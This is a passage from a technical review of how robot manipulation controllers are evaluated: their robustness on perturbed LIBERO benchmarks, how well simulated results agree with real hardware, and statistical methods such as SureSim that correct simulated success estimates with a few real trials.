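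A controller's LIBERO score is a poor predictor of its performance on altered scenes. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several controllers on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus variants. Two controllers with similar LIBERO scores, 97.0% and 96.55%, scored 55.3% and 81.1% respectively on the variants.

### Training on altered scenes

Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes, which raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. With changed camera views, which the new data included, the score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, partly because the training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees. With changed starting poses, which the new data did not include, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

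Training on LIBERO-Plus data raised the overall score of the model in *ZimaBlue* by 5.3 points and its camera score from 58.1% to 95.4%. Camera variants make up 16% of the benchmark, so the camera improvement would by itself raise the overall score by about 5.9 points. The model's combined score on the other six categories must therefore have fallen slightly.

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Fei and colleagues' further-trained controller on 11 faults in the robot's equipment. Its success rate was 17 points higher than ordinary OpenVLA-OFT's when the main camera was turned and 20 points higher when the camera was moved. The two controllers were within 2 points of each other on the eight faults that did not involve the main camera, such as a misaligned arm or a different control rate. RageVLA has a similar limit. Its training data varied positions but not colours or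 textures, and it succeeded in only 45% of the long tasks with altered objects, compared with 92% for π0.5.

### LIBERO-MOR: equal clean scores, unequal robustness

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven controllers under 22 kinds of disturbance to the images, the instruction, the arm's reported state, the commands and the scene. Each controller ran each of the 40 tasks five times for every disturbance at each of three strengths. With 200 clean runs, that makes 13,400 rollouts per controller and 93,800 in total. Every disturbed run has a clean run with the same task and starting state.

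| Controller | Clean | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00% | 62.68% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50% | 59.50% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.00% | 57.38% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50% | 48.64% |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% |

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA had the same score without perturbations, but their scores differed by 7.71 points under perturbation. Their true success rates without perturbations may also differ, since 190 successes in 200 runs give an exact 95% confidence interval of 91% to 97.6%.

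When Chen and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to the instruction, AVA-VLA almost always failed, while GR00T-N1.7 kept at least about 60% of its clean success rate. Because all 22 disturbances have equal weight, this one accounts for roughly 3 points of the 7.71-point gap. Those 3 points don't matter for a robot that only ever receives fixed, short instructions.

### How the mix and severity change the average

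A controller's average score on LIBERO-Plus also depends on how many variants of each kind the test contains. ABot-M0 succeeded in 94.9% of the variants with changed lighting, 65.7% of those with a changed camera and 60.8% of those with a changed starting pose, so its average could be anywhere from about 61% to 95%.

The mix of perturbations may also differ between published scores. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, with 96.2% for starting poses, 60.9% for cameras and 58.4% for layouts. With the benchmark's standard number of variants in each category, the reported rates would average at most 83.4%, even if the model never failed under image noise. Either the test used a different mix or one of the figures is wrong.

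Severity matters as much. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 and TBD-VLA both kept about two-thirds of their clean success under mild motion blur. Under strong blur, TBD-VLA still kept about 68%, but π0.5 kept only 0.5%. Testing only mild blur would have made them look equally robust. TBD-VLA's loss did not grow with the blur, so it may have another cause, such as a difference in how the clean and disturbed runs were set up.

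Fei and colleagues sorted the LIBERO-Plus variants into five difficulty levels by how many of four 2025 models solved each one, not by the size of the change. None of the four models solved any variant at level 5. Without training on altered scenes, the controller in *Leap-VLA* (2026) succeeded in 69.2% of variants overall, 80.4% at level 1 and 53.3% at level 5.

### One rollout per variant

LIBERO-Plus runs each variant once, so a developer can't conclude from a failure that the controller can't handle a particular camera angle. Ma and colleagues found that 101 variants had accidentally been run more than once, and in three of those variants the controller had succeeded once and failed once.

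Category averages are much more precise. ABot-M0's camera score comes from 1,599 variants, so its margin of error is about 2 points if the variants are treated as independent. But the variants all derive from the same 40 tasks, so adding more would provide little information about other tasks. The score is also for only one trained network.

### Do the changes resemble real ones?

Some of the alterations are unlikely in practice, such as the dense fog and doubled camera distance in LIBERO-Plus. Cui and colleagues chose faults that occur in laboratories, such as a bumped camera, worn gripper pads and a drifting calibration, and checked that every condition was solvable. Across eight controllers, success fell from 93.2% without faults to 91.4% at the mildest level, which included a 2-degree camera turn, then to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. These figures suggest that small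 everyday drift does little harm, but predicting a failure rate in use would also require data on how often each fault occurs.

Disturbances with the same name can differ between studies. Cui and colleagues added errors of up to 5 centimetres to the hand position reported to the controller, and average success did not change. Chen and colleagues added errors of 1 to 5 centimetres, and the seven controllers kept an average of 39% of their clean success. Larger errors in the reported angle do not explain the difference for OpenVLA-OFT, because it still succeeded in 97% of Cui and colleagues' Spatial rollouts when they completely corrupted the reported pose. One possible cause is where the error enters. When Cui and colleagues put a 2-centimetre error into the low-level program that moves the arm, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 96% to 47%.

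Changes also occur together in practice, but all four benchmarks base their main scores on one change at a time. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per pair. If one change cuts the success rate to 80% of its original value and another cuts it to 70%, independent effects would together cut it to 56%. The success rates for the pairs were consistently lower than this calculation predicts.

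## The same controllers in simulation and on hardware

The scores on LIBERO and its altered versions all come from a simulator. To find out whether such scores predict how well a controller works on a real robot, researchers run the same controllers in both settings and compare the results.

### Correlation and rank violation

There are two usual measures of agreement. Let Rᵢ be the success rate of controller i on the real machine and Sᵢ its success rate in simulation, with averages R̄ and S̄ over N controllers. The Pearson correlation is

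r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²].

It equals 1 if the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line and is close to 0 if R and S have no linear relation.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) depends on whether the simulator gets the order right. For each controller, the tester finds the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real difference among them. The MMRV is the average of these differences:

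MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| v(i, j),

where v(i, j) is 1 if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order and 0 if it does not. Swapping two controllers that are really one point apart adds almost nothing, while swapping two that are 50 points apart adds a lot.

Here are four invented controllers and two invented simulators:

| | Real | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 90% | 50% | 82% |
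| Controller B | 80% | 42% | 88% |
| Controller C | 70% | 31% | 62% |
| Controller D | 60% | 21% | 68% |
| Pearson correlation | – | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| MMRV | – | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average error | – | 39 points | 8 points |

The real rates differ from their average by 15, 5, −5 and −15 points, and simulator X's rates differ from theirs by 14, 6, −5 and −15, so r = 490/√(500 × 482) = 0.998. X also ranks all four controllers correctly, so its MMRV is zero. However, it understates every success rate by about 39 points. Simulator Y is off by only 8 points for each controller, but it reverses the order of A and B and of C and D. Each controller is therefore misranked against one whose real success rate differs by 10 points, which makes the MMRV 0.10.

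X is better for picking the best controller, but Y is better for checking whether controllers have a success rate of at least 75%. Y correctly passes A and B and rejects C and D, whereas X rejects all four.

The correlation also depends on which controllers the tester includes. Suppose a fifth controller fails every rollout in both settings. Y's correlation then rises from 0.73 to 0.97 and its MMRV falls to 0.08, although Y still ranks the same two pairs in the wrong order. Almost any simulator separates broken controllers from working ones, so a study that includes half-trained networks can report a high correlation even if its simulator can't separate the good controllers from one another.

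Small numbers of trials, by contrast, tend to lower the measured correlation. If four controllers had true success rates of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the simulator were perfect, 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts of each would typically give a correlation of only about 0.8. Testing few controllers also makes the correlation uncertain. With five controllers, the standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.9 runs from about 0.1 to 0.99.

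### From SIMPLER to scanned scenes

In robot manipulation, this kind of comparison goes back to SIMPLER (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024). *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits SIMPLER with first showing that a simulator can evaluate controllers trained for real robot arms, and takes both measures of agreement from it. SIMPLER pastes simulated objects and a simulated arm onto a photograph of the real background. This works only while the camera stays still, so it can't evaluate most recent vision-language-action models, which also use a camera on the robot's moving wrist.

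PolaRiS builds the whole scene in three dimensions instead. The user films the scene for two to five minutes. Using a form of Gaussian splatting, a program then fits many small coloured disks to the video until images rendered from the disks match it. A physics engine computes the motion using a surface model extracted from the same disks. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real scenes, each with one task, such as putting a pair of scissors in a container. They ran every controller 50 times in the simulated scene and 20 times in the real one, scoring how much of the task it completed. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 over the six scenes and was 0.81 in the worst. Each correlation is uncertain because they list training settings for only five controllers, two of them versions of π0. The similar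 results across six scenes reduce this concern somewhat.

The alternatives did much worse. The controllers' average action error on recorded data correlated poorly with their real performance, as expected under covariate shift. LIBERO also predicted real performance poorly, even though Jain and colleagues ran 4,500 LIBERO rollouts per controller and reported the training stage that agreed best with the real results. Nearly all the controllers scored close to the maximum in LIBERO, between 90% and 95%, so there was little variation to correlate with their performance on the real robot, which ranged from poor to good.

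PolaRiS reached its correlation of 0.9 only after Jain and colleagues fine-tuned each controller on a mixture of real data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Without fine-tuning, the correlation was too low to rank the controllers reliably, and too much fine-tuning lowered it again. A PolaRiS score therefore applies to a controller adapted to the simulator rather than to the original network.

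To find out why the unadapted controllers did badly, Jain and colleagues combined parts of the simulation with parts of the real setup. In one test, a controller received real images while the real arm copied the joint positions that a simulated arm had reached. Its performance did not drop. In the other, it received simulated images while the real arm carried out its commands, and performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. They conclude that the images cause most of the gap between simulation and hardware.

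However, the two tests differed in their objects as well as their images. In the first test, the arm handled real objects, while in the second, the simulator moved the objects and determined whether the task succeeded. The first test therefore shows that the simulated arm moves realistically, but the second cannot separate the effects of poor images from those of poor contact simulation.

### A bias that depends on where the controller trained

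Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GSWorld*, also render scanned scenes with Gaussian splatting. They trained two kinds of controller, ACT and π0, on real demonstrations of four tasks, then ran each one 25 times in simulation and 10 times on the real arm. The scores include half credit for completing part of a task.

| Task | ACT, real | ACT, simulated | π0, real | π0, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
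| Place a bottle on a box | 50% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Pour sauce | 40% | 28% | 60% | 40% |
| Stack two cans | 50% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Arrange two cans | 60% | 48% | 60% | 50% |

The correlation over these eight pairs is 0.87. In the three tasks where the two controllers really differed, the simulator ranked them correctly. But it understated all eight scores by 6 to 20 points.

The bias reverses for controllers trained in the simulator. Jiang and colleagues trained networks for the same four tasks over five rounds, using only simulated demonstrations. After the last round, the networks trained with DAgger averaged 75% in simulation and 64% on the real arm.

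Both biases make sense if each controller does best in the setting it learned from. Simulated images differ slightly from those a network trained on real images has seen, and vice versa. Simulation can then fairly compare controllers with the same kind of training, but not controllers with different kinds. In simulation, the third-round DAgger networks beat π0 by 54.5% to 43.5%. On the real arm they lost by 47.5% to 55%, although with 40 real trials on each side this reversal could be due to chance.

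The gap between simulated and real scores also grew as DAgger went on, from 5 points in the first round to 11 in the fifth. For networks trained on the same number of ordinary simulated demonstrations, the gap was 5 points in both cases. This may be because DAgger corrects failures that occur in the simulator, some of which would never occur in reality. DAgger was still worthwhile, because its networks also scored higher on the real arm, 64% against 55%.

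### Soft objects

In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) use two tasks with soft objects, which are harder to simulate than rigid cans and boxes. One is packing a plush toy into a small box, and the other is threading a rope through a clip. A third task is pushing a rigid T-shaped block into position. They model each soft object as a dense network of masses and springs, and fit each spring's stiffness to a video of a person handling the object. They also correct the colours, because they scan the scene with a phone but the robot has a different camera.

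They trained four kinds of controller on real data only and tested them at several stages of training. They used the same starting positions in simulation and on hardware: 20 for the toy, 27 for the rope and 16 for the block. The table gives the correlation for their full simulator, for two versions with a part left out, and for Isaac Lab, a general-purpose simulator that couldn't simulate the toy stably.

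| Simulator | Toy | Rope | T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| Isaac Lab | – | 0.237 | 0.649 |

Which part of the simulator matters most depends on the task. For the toy, the physics matters most because the limbs have to bend the right way to fit in the box. For the block, the wrong friction barely changed the correlation between simulation and hardware, but the wrong colours nearly halved it because the controllers misjudged where to push. Good agreement on one task is therefore weak evidence of good agreement on another, even in the same simulator.

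Including half-trained networks raises these correlations by spreading out the scores. Individual success rates are much less certain. A controller that succeeds from 8 of the 16 starting positions has an exact 95% interval of about 25% to 75%, if the starts are treated as random draws. Zhang and colleagues note that the simulated and real rates sometimes differed but still rose and fell together during training. The simulator was useful for deciding when to stop training. For one controller on the toy task, both rates peaked at 5,000 training steps and were much lower at 7,000.

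### Similar scores from different motions

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation between simulation and reality of 0.84 for progress scores, which give credit for part of a task, and 0.74 for success rates. Unlike the other figures, these compare one controller's scores on eight tasks rather than several controllers on the same task. They therefore measure how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for this controller, and are little evidence of how well it predicts which of two controllers is better.

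The company calibrated its simulated arms until they followed recorded motions to within millimetres, and trained the controller only on real data. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96 on five ordinary tasks, but success in simulation was low on three tasks that need precision. The controller placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones.

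Recordings of the runs partly explain the difference. In one of the ordinary tasks, putting a spoon in a bowl, the controller succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. On the real robot, it picked up the spoon on the first try. In simulation, it made repeated attempts in nearly every run, including about ten in one run. The success rates are fairly close only because a missed grasp does no harm in this task and the controller can keep trying.

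A failed attempt to grasp the glasses can fold their legs, which leaves the controller in a state that was not in its training data. The same small error in simulated grasping therefore lowers the score by 20 points in one task and 70 in the other. If X Square Robot had published results for only the five ordinary tasks, the simulator would have looked almost perfect.

### Learned video simulators

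Some recent simulators use a neural network instead of a physics engine. The network learns from recordings of a real robot to predict the next camera image from the last few images and the robot's action. The controller chooses an action based on the predicted image, and the network then predicts the image that follows. Such a simulator needs no scan and no model of each object, but any error in a predicted image affects the controller's next action and every later prediction.

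Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a network of this kind for each of four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope, placing a mug on a plate and sweeping up small pieces. Each network was trained on about 600 recordings of a robot handling the objects and ran stably for more than ten minutes at 15 images per second. The researchers tested four kinds of controller at several stages of training, starting each from the same 20 positions in the learned simulator and on the real robot.

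Wang and colleagues plot the two sets of scores against each other and describe the correlation as strong in all four tasks. The simulated scores tended to be slightly too high in every task except block pushing. This is the opposite of GSWorld's bias, although these controllers had also learned from real data. The network may sometimes predict a successful grasp where the real gripper would slip, but this is a guess because they don't compare individual runs.

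The learned simulator also produced training data, which is a harder test because a controller can learn the simulator's mistakes. A controller called Diffusion Policy scored 88% when it learned only from simulated demonstrations and 90% when it learned only from real ones. For π0.5, the scores were 73% and 89%. These averages are based on ten real-world runs per task, so the 2-point difference for Diffusion Policy means little, but the 16-point loss for π0.5 is large.

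Contact is a known weakness of these simulators. Jain and colleagues ran their controllers in Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, and had people score the resulting videos. When the arm touched an object, the model often produced impossible images that were hard to score. Ctrl-World clearly misranked some controllers, with an MMRV of 0.22. It had to simulate varied scenes, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each task.

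Neither study tests unfamiliar actions well. Wang and colleagues drew their 20 starting positions from the simulator's training distribution and restricted the robot's movements in some tasks, for example to a flat plane for block pushing. A half-trained or disturbed controller may take actions that aren't in the recordings. The network will still predict an image for these actions, but nothing in its design requires the image to obey physics.

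### Wrong advice about robustness training

The paired studies so far compared different kinds of network and stages of training under ordinary conditions. None tested whether a simulator correctly measures the benefit of robustness training. A study of a drifting car comes closer to testing this, and its simulation results were badly misleading.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, built a one-tenth-scale car with a separate motor for each wheel and trained a network to drift it along a given path. They trained the network by reinforcement learning in simulation, not by imitation. During training they varied the path, the starting state, the grip of the tyres, and a disturbing force on the tyres that changed gradually from step to step. To see which of these variations mattered, they trained four more networks, each without one of them, and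 ran all five through 100 simulated figures of eight. The test used a wider range of tyre properties and stronger disturbances than the training.

| Training | Success in simulation | Average path error in simulation | Worked on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four variations | 75% | 0.146 m | Yes |
| Without tyre variation | 73% | 0.158 m | No |
| Without varied starts | 46% | 0.233 m | No |
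| Without disturbances | 80% | 0.159 m | No |
| Without varied paths | 73% | 0.222 m | No |

Based only on the success rates in simulation, a developer would have kept the varied starts and might have dropped the other three variations. The network trained without disturbances had the highest success rate, although a difference of 5 points over 100 runs is well within chance. On the real car, only the network trained with all four variations worked. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many real attempts the other four networks made, so it is unclear how completely they failed.

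The simulated test was already harder than the training, but it couldn't include effects that the simulator doesn't model. The simulated car moves in a flat plane, has no motor dynamics, and doesn't shift its weight sideways in a corner. Training with random forces on the tyres may have made the network tolerant of these missing effects, even though the forces didn't model them. A test in the same simulator could not measure that benefit.

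Even the network that worked behaved differently on the simulated and real cars. On a track of varying curvature, it kept the right wheels turning faster in simulation and the left wheels faster in reality. Its average path error over six runs rose from 0.075 metres in simulation to 0.231 metres in reality. On the figure of eight, the error rose from 0.138 to 0.221 metres.

The result comes from one small car and one training run of each version, and it may not carry over to imitation learning. However, an imitation-learned controller can inherit such a weakness from an expert tuned in the same simulator.

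### Where the differences come from

Missing dynamics like those of the car are only one cause. Contact is another, because small errors in friction, stiffness or shape determine whether a grasp holds. The usual calibration doesn't help much with contact. X Square Robot adjusted its simulated arms by replaying recorded movements and comparing the paths of the hands, but it notes that the best-matching settings may not be best for tasks with a lot of contact. PolaRiS uses the physics engine's default values for friction and similar properties, and the user estimates each object's mass.

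Either the hardware or the simulator can introduce a delay that the other lacks. In Ciftci and colleagues' flights, the real drone had a response delay that was absent in simulation, and the safety filter did not account for it. X Square Robot's simulator adds a delay because, by default, it draws the previous step's camera image while computing the next step, so the controller always receives images one step late. This halves the computing time, but the company recommends it only for tasks that tolerate the lag.

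Simulated and real images can differ in ways too small for a person to notice, such as the slight changes in lighting and missing shadows between objects that Jain and colleagues suspect. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of better images on controllers trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The controllers succeeded in 30% and 20% of real trials on two tasks with Gaussian splatting, compared with 0% and 5% with the simulator's standard images.

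A real robot may also have to work out things that the simulator provides. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, trained a two-wheeled robot by reinforcement learning to ride mountain-bike trails. In simulation, the controller reads the shape of the ground and the trail's edges from an exact map. On a real trail, the robot has to build that map from cameras and laser scanners while riding, with parts of the ground hidden from view. To prepare the controller for this, Jenelten and colleagues randomly changed the labels of some points along the trail's edge in their detailed simulated copies of real courses.

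Finally, a controller can score well by exploiting a simulator's errors. Suppose the simulated gripper holds anything it touches. Reinforcement learning will find careless grasps that work only in that simulator, because they earn as much reward as careful ones and may be quicker. Training a network to imitate a careful person doesn't encourage such grasps, but choosing the saved version with the best simulated score can still favor them. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing the controller in one simulator and testing it in another with different physics.

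### Agreement on safety

All the correlations above are for success or progress. A developer who adds a safety filter needs to know whether the simulator also predicts collisions, excessive forces and other violations, but none of the paired robot-arm studies measured this.

Similar success rates in simulation and on hardware don't imply similar safety results. In the spoon task, the success rates were 100% and 80%. If the safety rule had allowed the gripper to miss the spoon at most once, nearly every simulated run would have broken it, while the smooth real runs would have complied. The simulator would have raised false alarms. An error in the other direction, such as simulated contact forces that are too low, would hide real violations.

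In the MPC-SafeGIL flights, two controllers ranked in the same order by safety rate as they had in simulation, but with only two controllers, this would happen half the time by chance. Jenelten and colleagues report that in simulation their bicycle failed up to ten times less often than versions with separate navigation and steering. For the real trail, they report speed instead. Their controller rode 2.3 times as fast as an earlier one that a person had steered remotely, which doesn't establish whether the difference in failures holds outdoors.

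The small number of real trials is a large part of the problem. If a controller violates a limit in 2% of real rollouts, a test of 20 rollouts has a two-in-three chance of containing no violation. A correlation between several such rates would be almost entirely noise. Measured margins are more informative because every rollout provides one. A tester can start the simulated and real machines from the same state and compare the closest approach to an obstacle or the highest force on an object. These paired trials show whether the simulator underestimates safety margins or overestimates them, and developers can also use them to correct a simulated estimate.

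## Correcting simulated estimates with a few real trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that uses matched real and simulated trials to correct a controller's simulated success rate. SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few real measurements with many predictions. Astronomers, for example, can classify a few galaxies by hand, classify the rest with a vision model, and use the hand-classified ones to correct for the model's errors.

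### The estimator

The tester draws test conditions at random, such as an object and its starting position. In n of these conditions, the controller runs both on the real robot, with score Yᵢ, and in a simulated copy of the same scene, with score fᵢ. In N further conditions, it runs only in simulation. A score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimate of the real success rate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

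where the first sum covers the further simulated runs and the second covers the pairs.

Suppose the controller succeeds in 62% of the further simulated runs. In the pairs, it succeeds in 66% of simulated runs and 72% of real ones. Adding this 6-point difference to 62% gives an estimated real success rate of 68%. The estimate is lower than the 72% measured in the real runs because the paired conditions were slightly easier than average in simulation, and probably in reality too.

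If the true success rates are s in simulation and p in reality, the first average has expected value s and the second has expected value p − s. They add up to p, however wrong s is. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Extra simulated runs shrink only the first term. The second term depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies across conditions, so an error that is the same in every condition adds nothing to it.

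A poor match between a real scene and its simulated copy makes the differences in outcome vary more but doesn't bias the estimate. Choosing easy conditions for the hardware trials biases the estimate, because the pairs must be a random sample of the same conditions as the further runs. Tuning the simulator until it reproduces the real outcomes in the pairs also causes bias, since the remaining differences then understate the simulator's errors elsewhere. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces paired simulations with a trained network and keeps the real trials that train the network separate from those that correct it.

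### A worked example

Suppose the real success rate is 70% and the tester has 50 pairs and 1,000 further simulated runs. With the 50 real trials alone, the standard error is √(0.21/50) = 0.065. Now suppose the real and simulated outcomes differ in 10% of pairs, half of them in each direction. The variance of the differences is 0.10, and the standard error falls to

√(0.10/50 + 0.21/1,000) = 0.047.

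Getting the same precision without a simulator would take about 95 real trials. Running a million simulations instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error only to 0.045.

If the outcomes differ in 25% of pairs, the standard error rises to 0.072, which is larger than it would be using the real trials alone. With these numbers, the correction helps only if the outcomes differ in fewer than about 20% of pairs.

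### Weighting the simulator

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this harm by giving the simulator a weight λ:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ + λ [(1/N) Σ fⱼ − (1/n) Σ fᵢ].

With λ = 1, this is the estimator above, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the real trials. The bracket has expected value zero, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [Var(f)(1 + n/N)].

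The next table applies this to the same example. At 42%, the simulated outcomes contain no information about the real ones.

| Pairs with different outcomes | Standard error, real trials alone | Unweighted correction | Best λ | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.065 | 0.047 | 0.73 | 0.043 |
| 25% | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.39 | 0.060 |
| 42% | 0.065 | 0.093 | 0 | 0.065 |

In practice the tester has to estimate λ, usually from the same few pairs. If 50 pairs show a correlation of 0.4, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.61. Angelopoulos and colleagues find that tuning λ is "essentially never worse" than using the real data alone, but their confidence intervals are exact only for large samples. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method that also chooses its weight from the data. On artificial data with 100 pairs and thousands of simulated results,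 its intervals sometimes contained the true average less often than they should have.

SureSim uses λ = 1 and an interval that is valid for any number of pairs. A more cautious version allocates a quarter of the permitted error rate to an interval computed from the real trials alone, which limits the harm from a poor simulator.

### SureSim's robot experiments

Badithela and colleagues tested two imitation-learned controllers on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. For the additional simulated runs, they used more than 2,100 models from an existing collection.

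The first controller, a diffusion policy, was trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, so nearly all the test objects were new to it. The second was π0, fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object in a box, using 40 demonstrations of each. Scores included partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. Both controllers' outputs are partly random, so the real and simulated runs used the same random seed. Each simulated score was an average over 20 starting positions within a 2-centimetre square, because a single simulated run predicts a single real run poorly.

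Each test used 60 pairs, and the results are averages over 100 random selections of the data.

| | Diffusion policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Correlation of real and simulated scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
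| Hardware trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

For the diffusion policy, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting an interval that narrow from real trials alone would take about 80 objects instead of 60. Each object's score was an average over five starting positions, so the 60-object test took 300 robot runs.

Judging by the variances alone, the gain would be larger, with 60 pairs worth roughly 100 real evaluations. Part of that gain is lost because the interval has to be valid for small samples. For π0, the benefit of extra simulations levelled off after about 500.

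The last column leaves out π0's hardest starting position. Without that position, the controller succeeded almost every time, and its few real failures didn't match those in simulation. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so the correction couldn't help. The same problem is likely with any controller that is nearly good enough to deploy.

The π0 results also raise doubt about whether the additional objects are comparable to the paired ones. With four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the additional ones. SureSim attributes this gap to chance in the choice of pairs and lowers the estimate to about 0.78, although the real average was 0.825. This correction is wrong if the additional objects are harder. Badithela and colleagues assume both sets come from the same distribution and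 note that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

### Using simulators without matched pairs

Some real scenes are impossible to reproduce in simulation, and a developer may have a lot of older data that doesn't match anything in the current test. Luo and colleagues train a network on such data to predict the real score from a description of the scene. This prediction replaces fᵢ in the estimator. On driving and robot-arm tasks, this reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. The developer still needs real trials from the deployment conditions and descriptions of additional scenes from those conditions.

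In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) test each possible value of the real average with bets on the real trials, as in N-SCORE, instead of correcting the simulated estimate. They rule out a value once the bets have won enough. Simulated results determine only the size and direction of the bets, so a bad simulator can widen the interval but can't make it invalid.

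The method's intervals were on average 32% narrower than those of the comparison methods with up to 30 real trials, and 10% narrower with up to 10. However, most of the "simulators" were artificial distributions with a range of means and variances, not models of a robot. On a walking robot, three physics simulations did about as well overall as these artificial distributions. The gain therefore seems to come largely from better betting, so it is weak evidence that simulating the robot helps.

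### Comparing two controllers

The same correction applies to the difference between two controllers, A and B. The tester takes the simulated difference and adds the average of (Y_A − f_A) − (Y_B − f_B) over conditions in which both controllers ran on the robot and in simulation.

A simulator that makes each controller's estimated success rate more precise can still make the estimated difference between them less precise. The earlier pair of controllers have success rates of 60% and 70%, and their outcomes differ on 16% of shared draws. With 50 shared real draws, the standard error of the difference is √(0.15/50) = 0.055. Suppose the simulated outcome is wrong in 10% of conditions for each controller, and the errors for A and B are uncorrelated. The error variances then add up to 0.20, and the unweighted correction raises the standard error to about 0.065. The correction helps only if the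 simulator tends to be wrong about both controllers in the same conditions, so that the errors cancel.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026) found almost no such cancellation in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*. They trained 45 controllers by reinforcement learning for each of two simulated walking and running tasks, treating the physics simulator as reality and a learned model of it as the simulator. The learned model ranked about 98% of pairs of controllers correctly on one task and 90% on the other. Yet the correlation between its errors for two controllers started from the same state averaged only 0.007 and 0.09, and matching the starts changed the standard deviation by less than 3%. Ariq and Ahmad attribute this to the two controllers soon reaching different states, where the model makes different errors.

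Good rankings in simulation don't guarantee that matched trials will save hardware time. Ariq and Ahmad's method, RAVEL, uses the model to choose which controllers to compare, but eliminates one only when estimates corrected with real trials support doing so. With eight test runs per controller, it certified a winner in 13% of cases on one task and in none on the other, partly because its intervals are very conservative.

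*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several controllers and counts only real trials as evidence. It uses simulated results to divide its permitted error rate among the comparisons, giving more to those that look easy to settle. In a towel-folding test, a video simulator whose scores correlated at 0.89 with the real ones reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195. When the correlation was only 0.05, the number of trials stayed about the same and the guarantee on the error rate still held. *AnyRank* leaves replacing real trials with simulated ones to future work.

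### Assuming a limit on the gap

A tester with no real trials can assume a limit, δ, on how much the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one. Vincent and colleagues describe how to add such a limit to an exact bound in their 2023 work on simulated rollouts. If 300 simulated runs contain no failures, the simulated failure rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. With δ = 5%, the real rate is at most 6%. Another 29,700 runs without failures would lower this bound only to 5.01%.

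The method also covers continuous costs, such as a drone's largest distance from its path. For these, δ is the most by which the share of simulated rollouts at or below any given cost can exceed the share of real ones. If δ is 5%, the tester bounds the cost that 90% of real rollouts stay below by computing the simulated bound for 95%. Covering 99% of real rollouts would require a simulated bound for 104%, which doesn't exist, so the method cannot bound the cost of the worst 5% of real rollouts.

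Vincent and colleagues tested the failure bound on a simulated four-legged robot whose starting states varied more than in the simulator used to compute the bound. The bound was as reliable as claimed whenever the failure rate rose by no more than δ. They acknowledge that choosing δ for a real robot may be hard. As Chen and Weng point out, the result is valid only if the assumed gap is right, and a cautious choice of gap loosens the bound.

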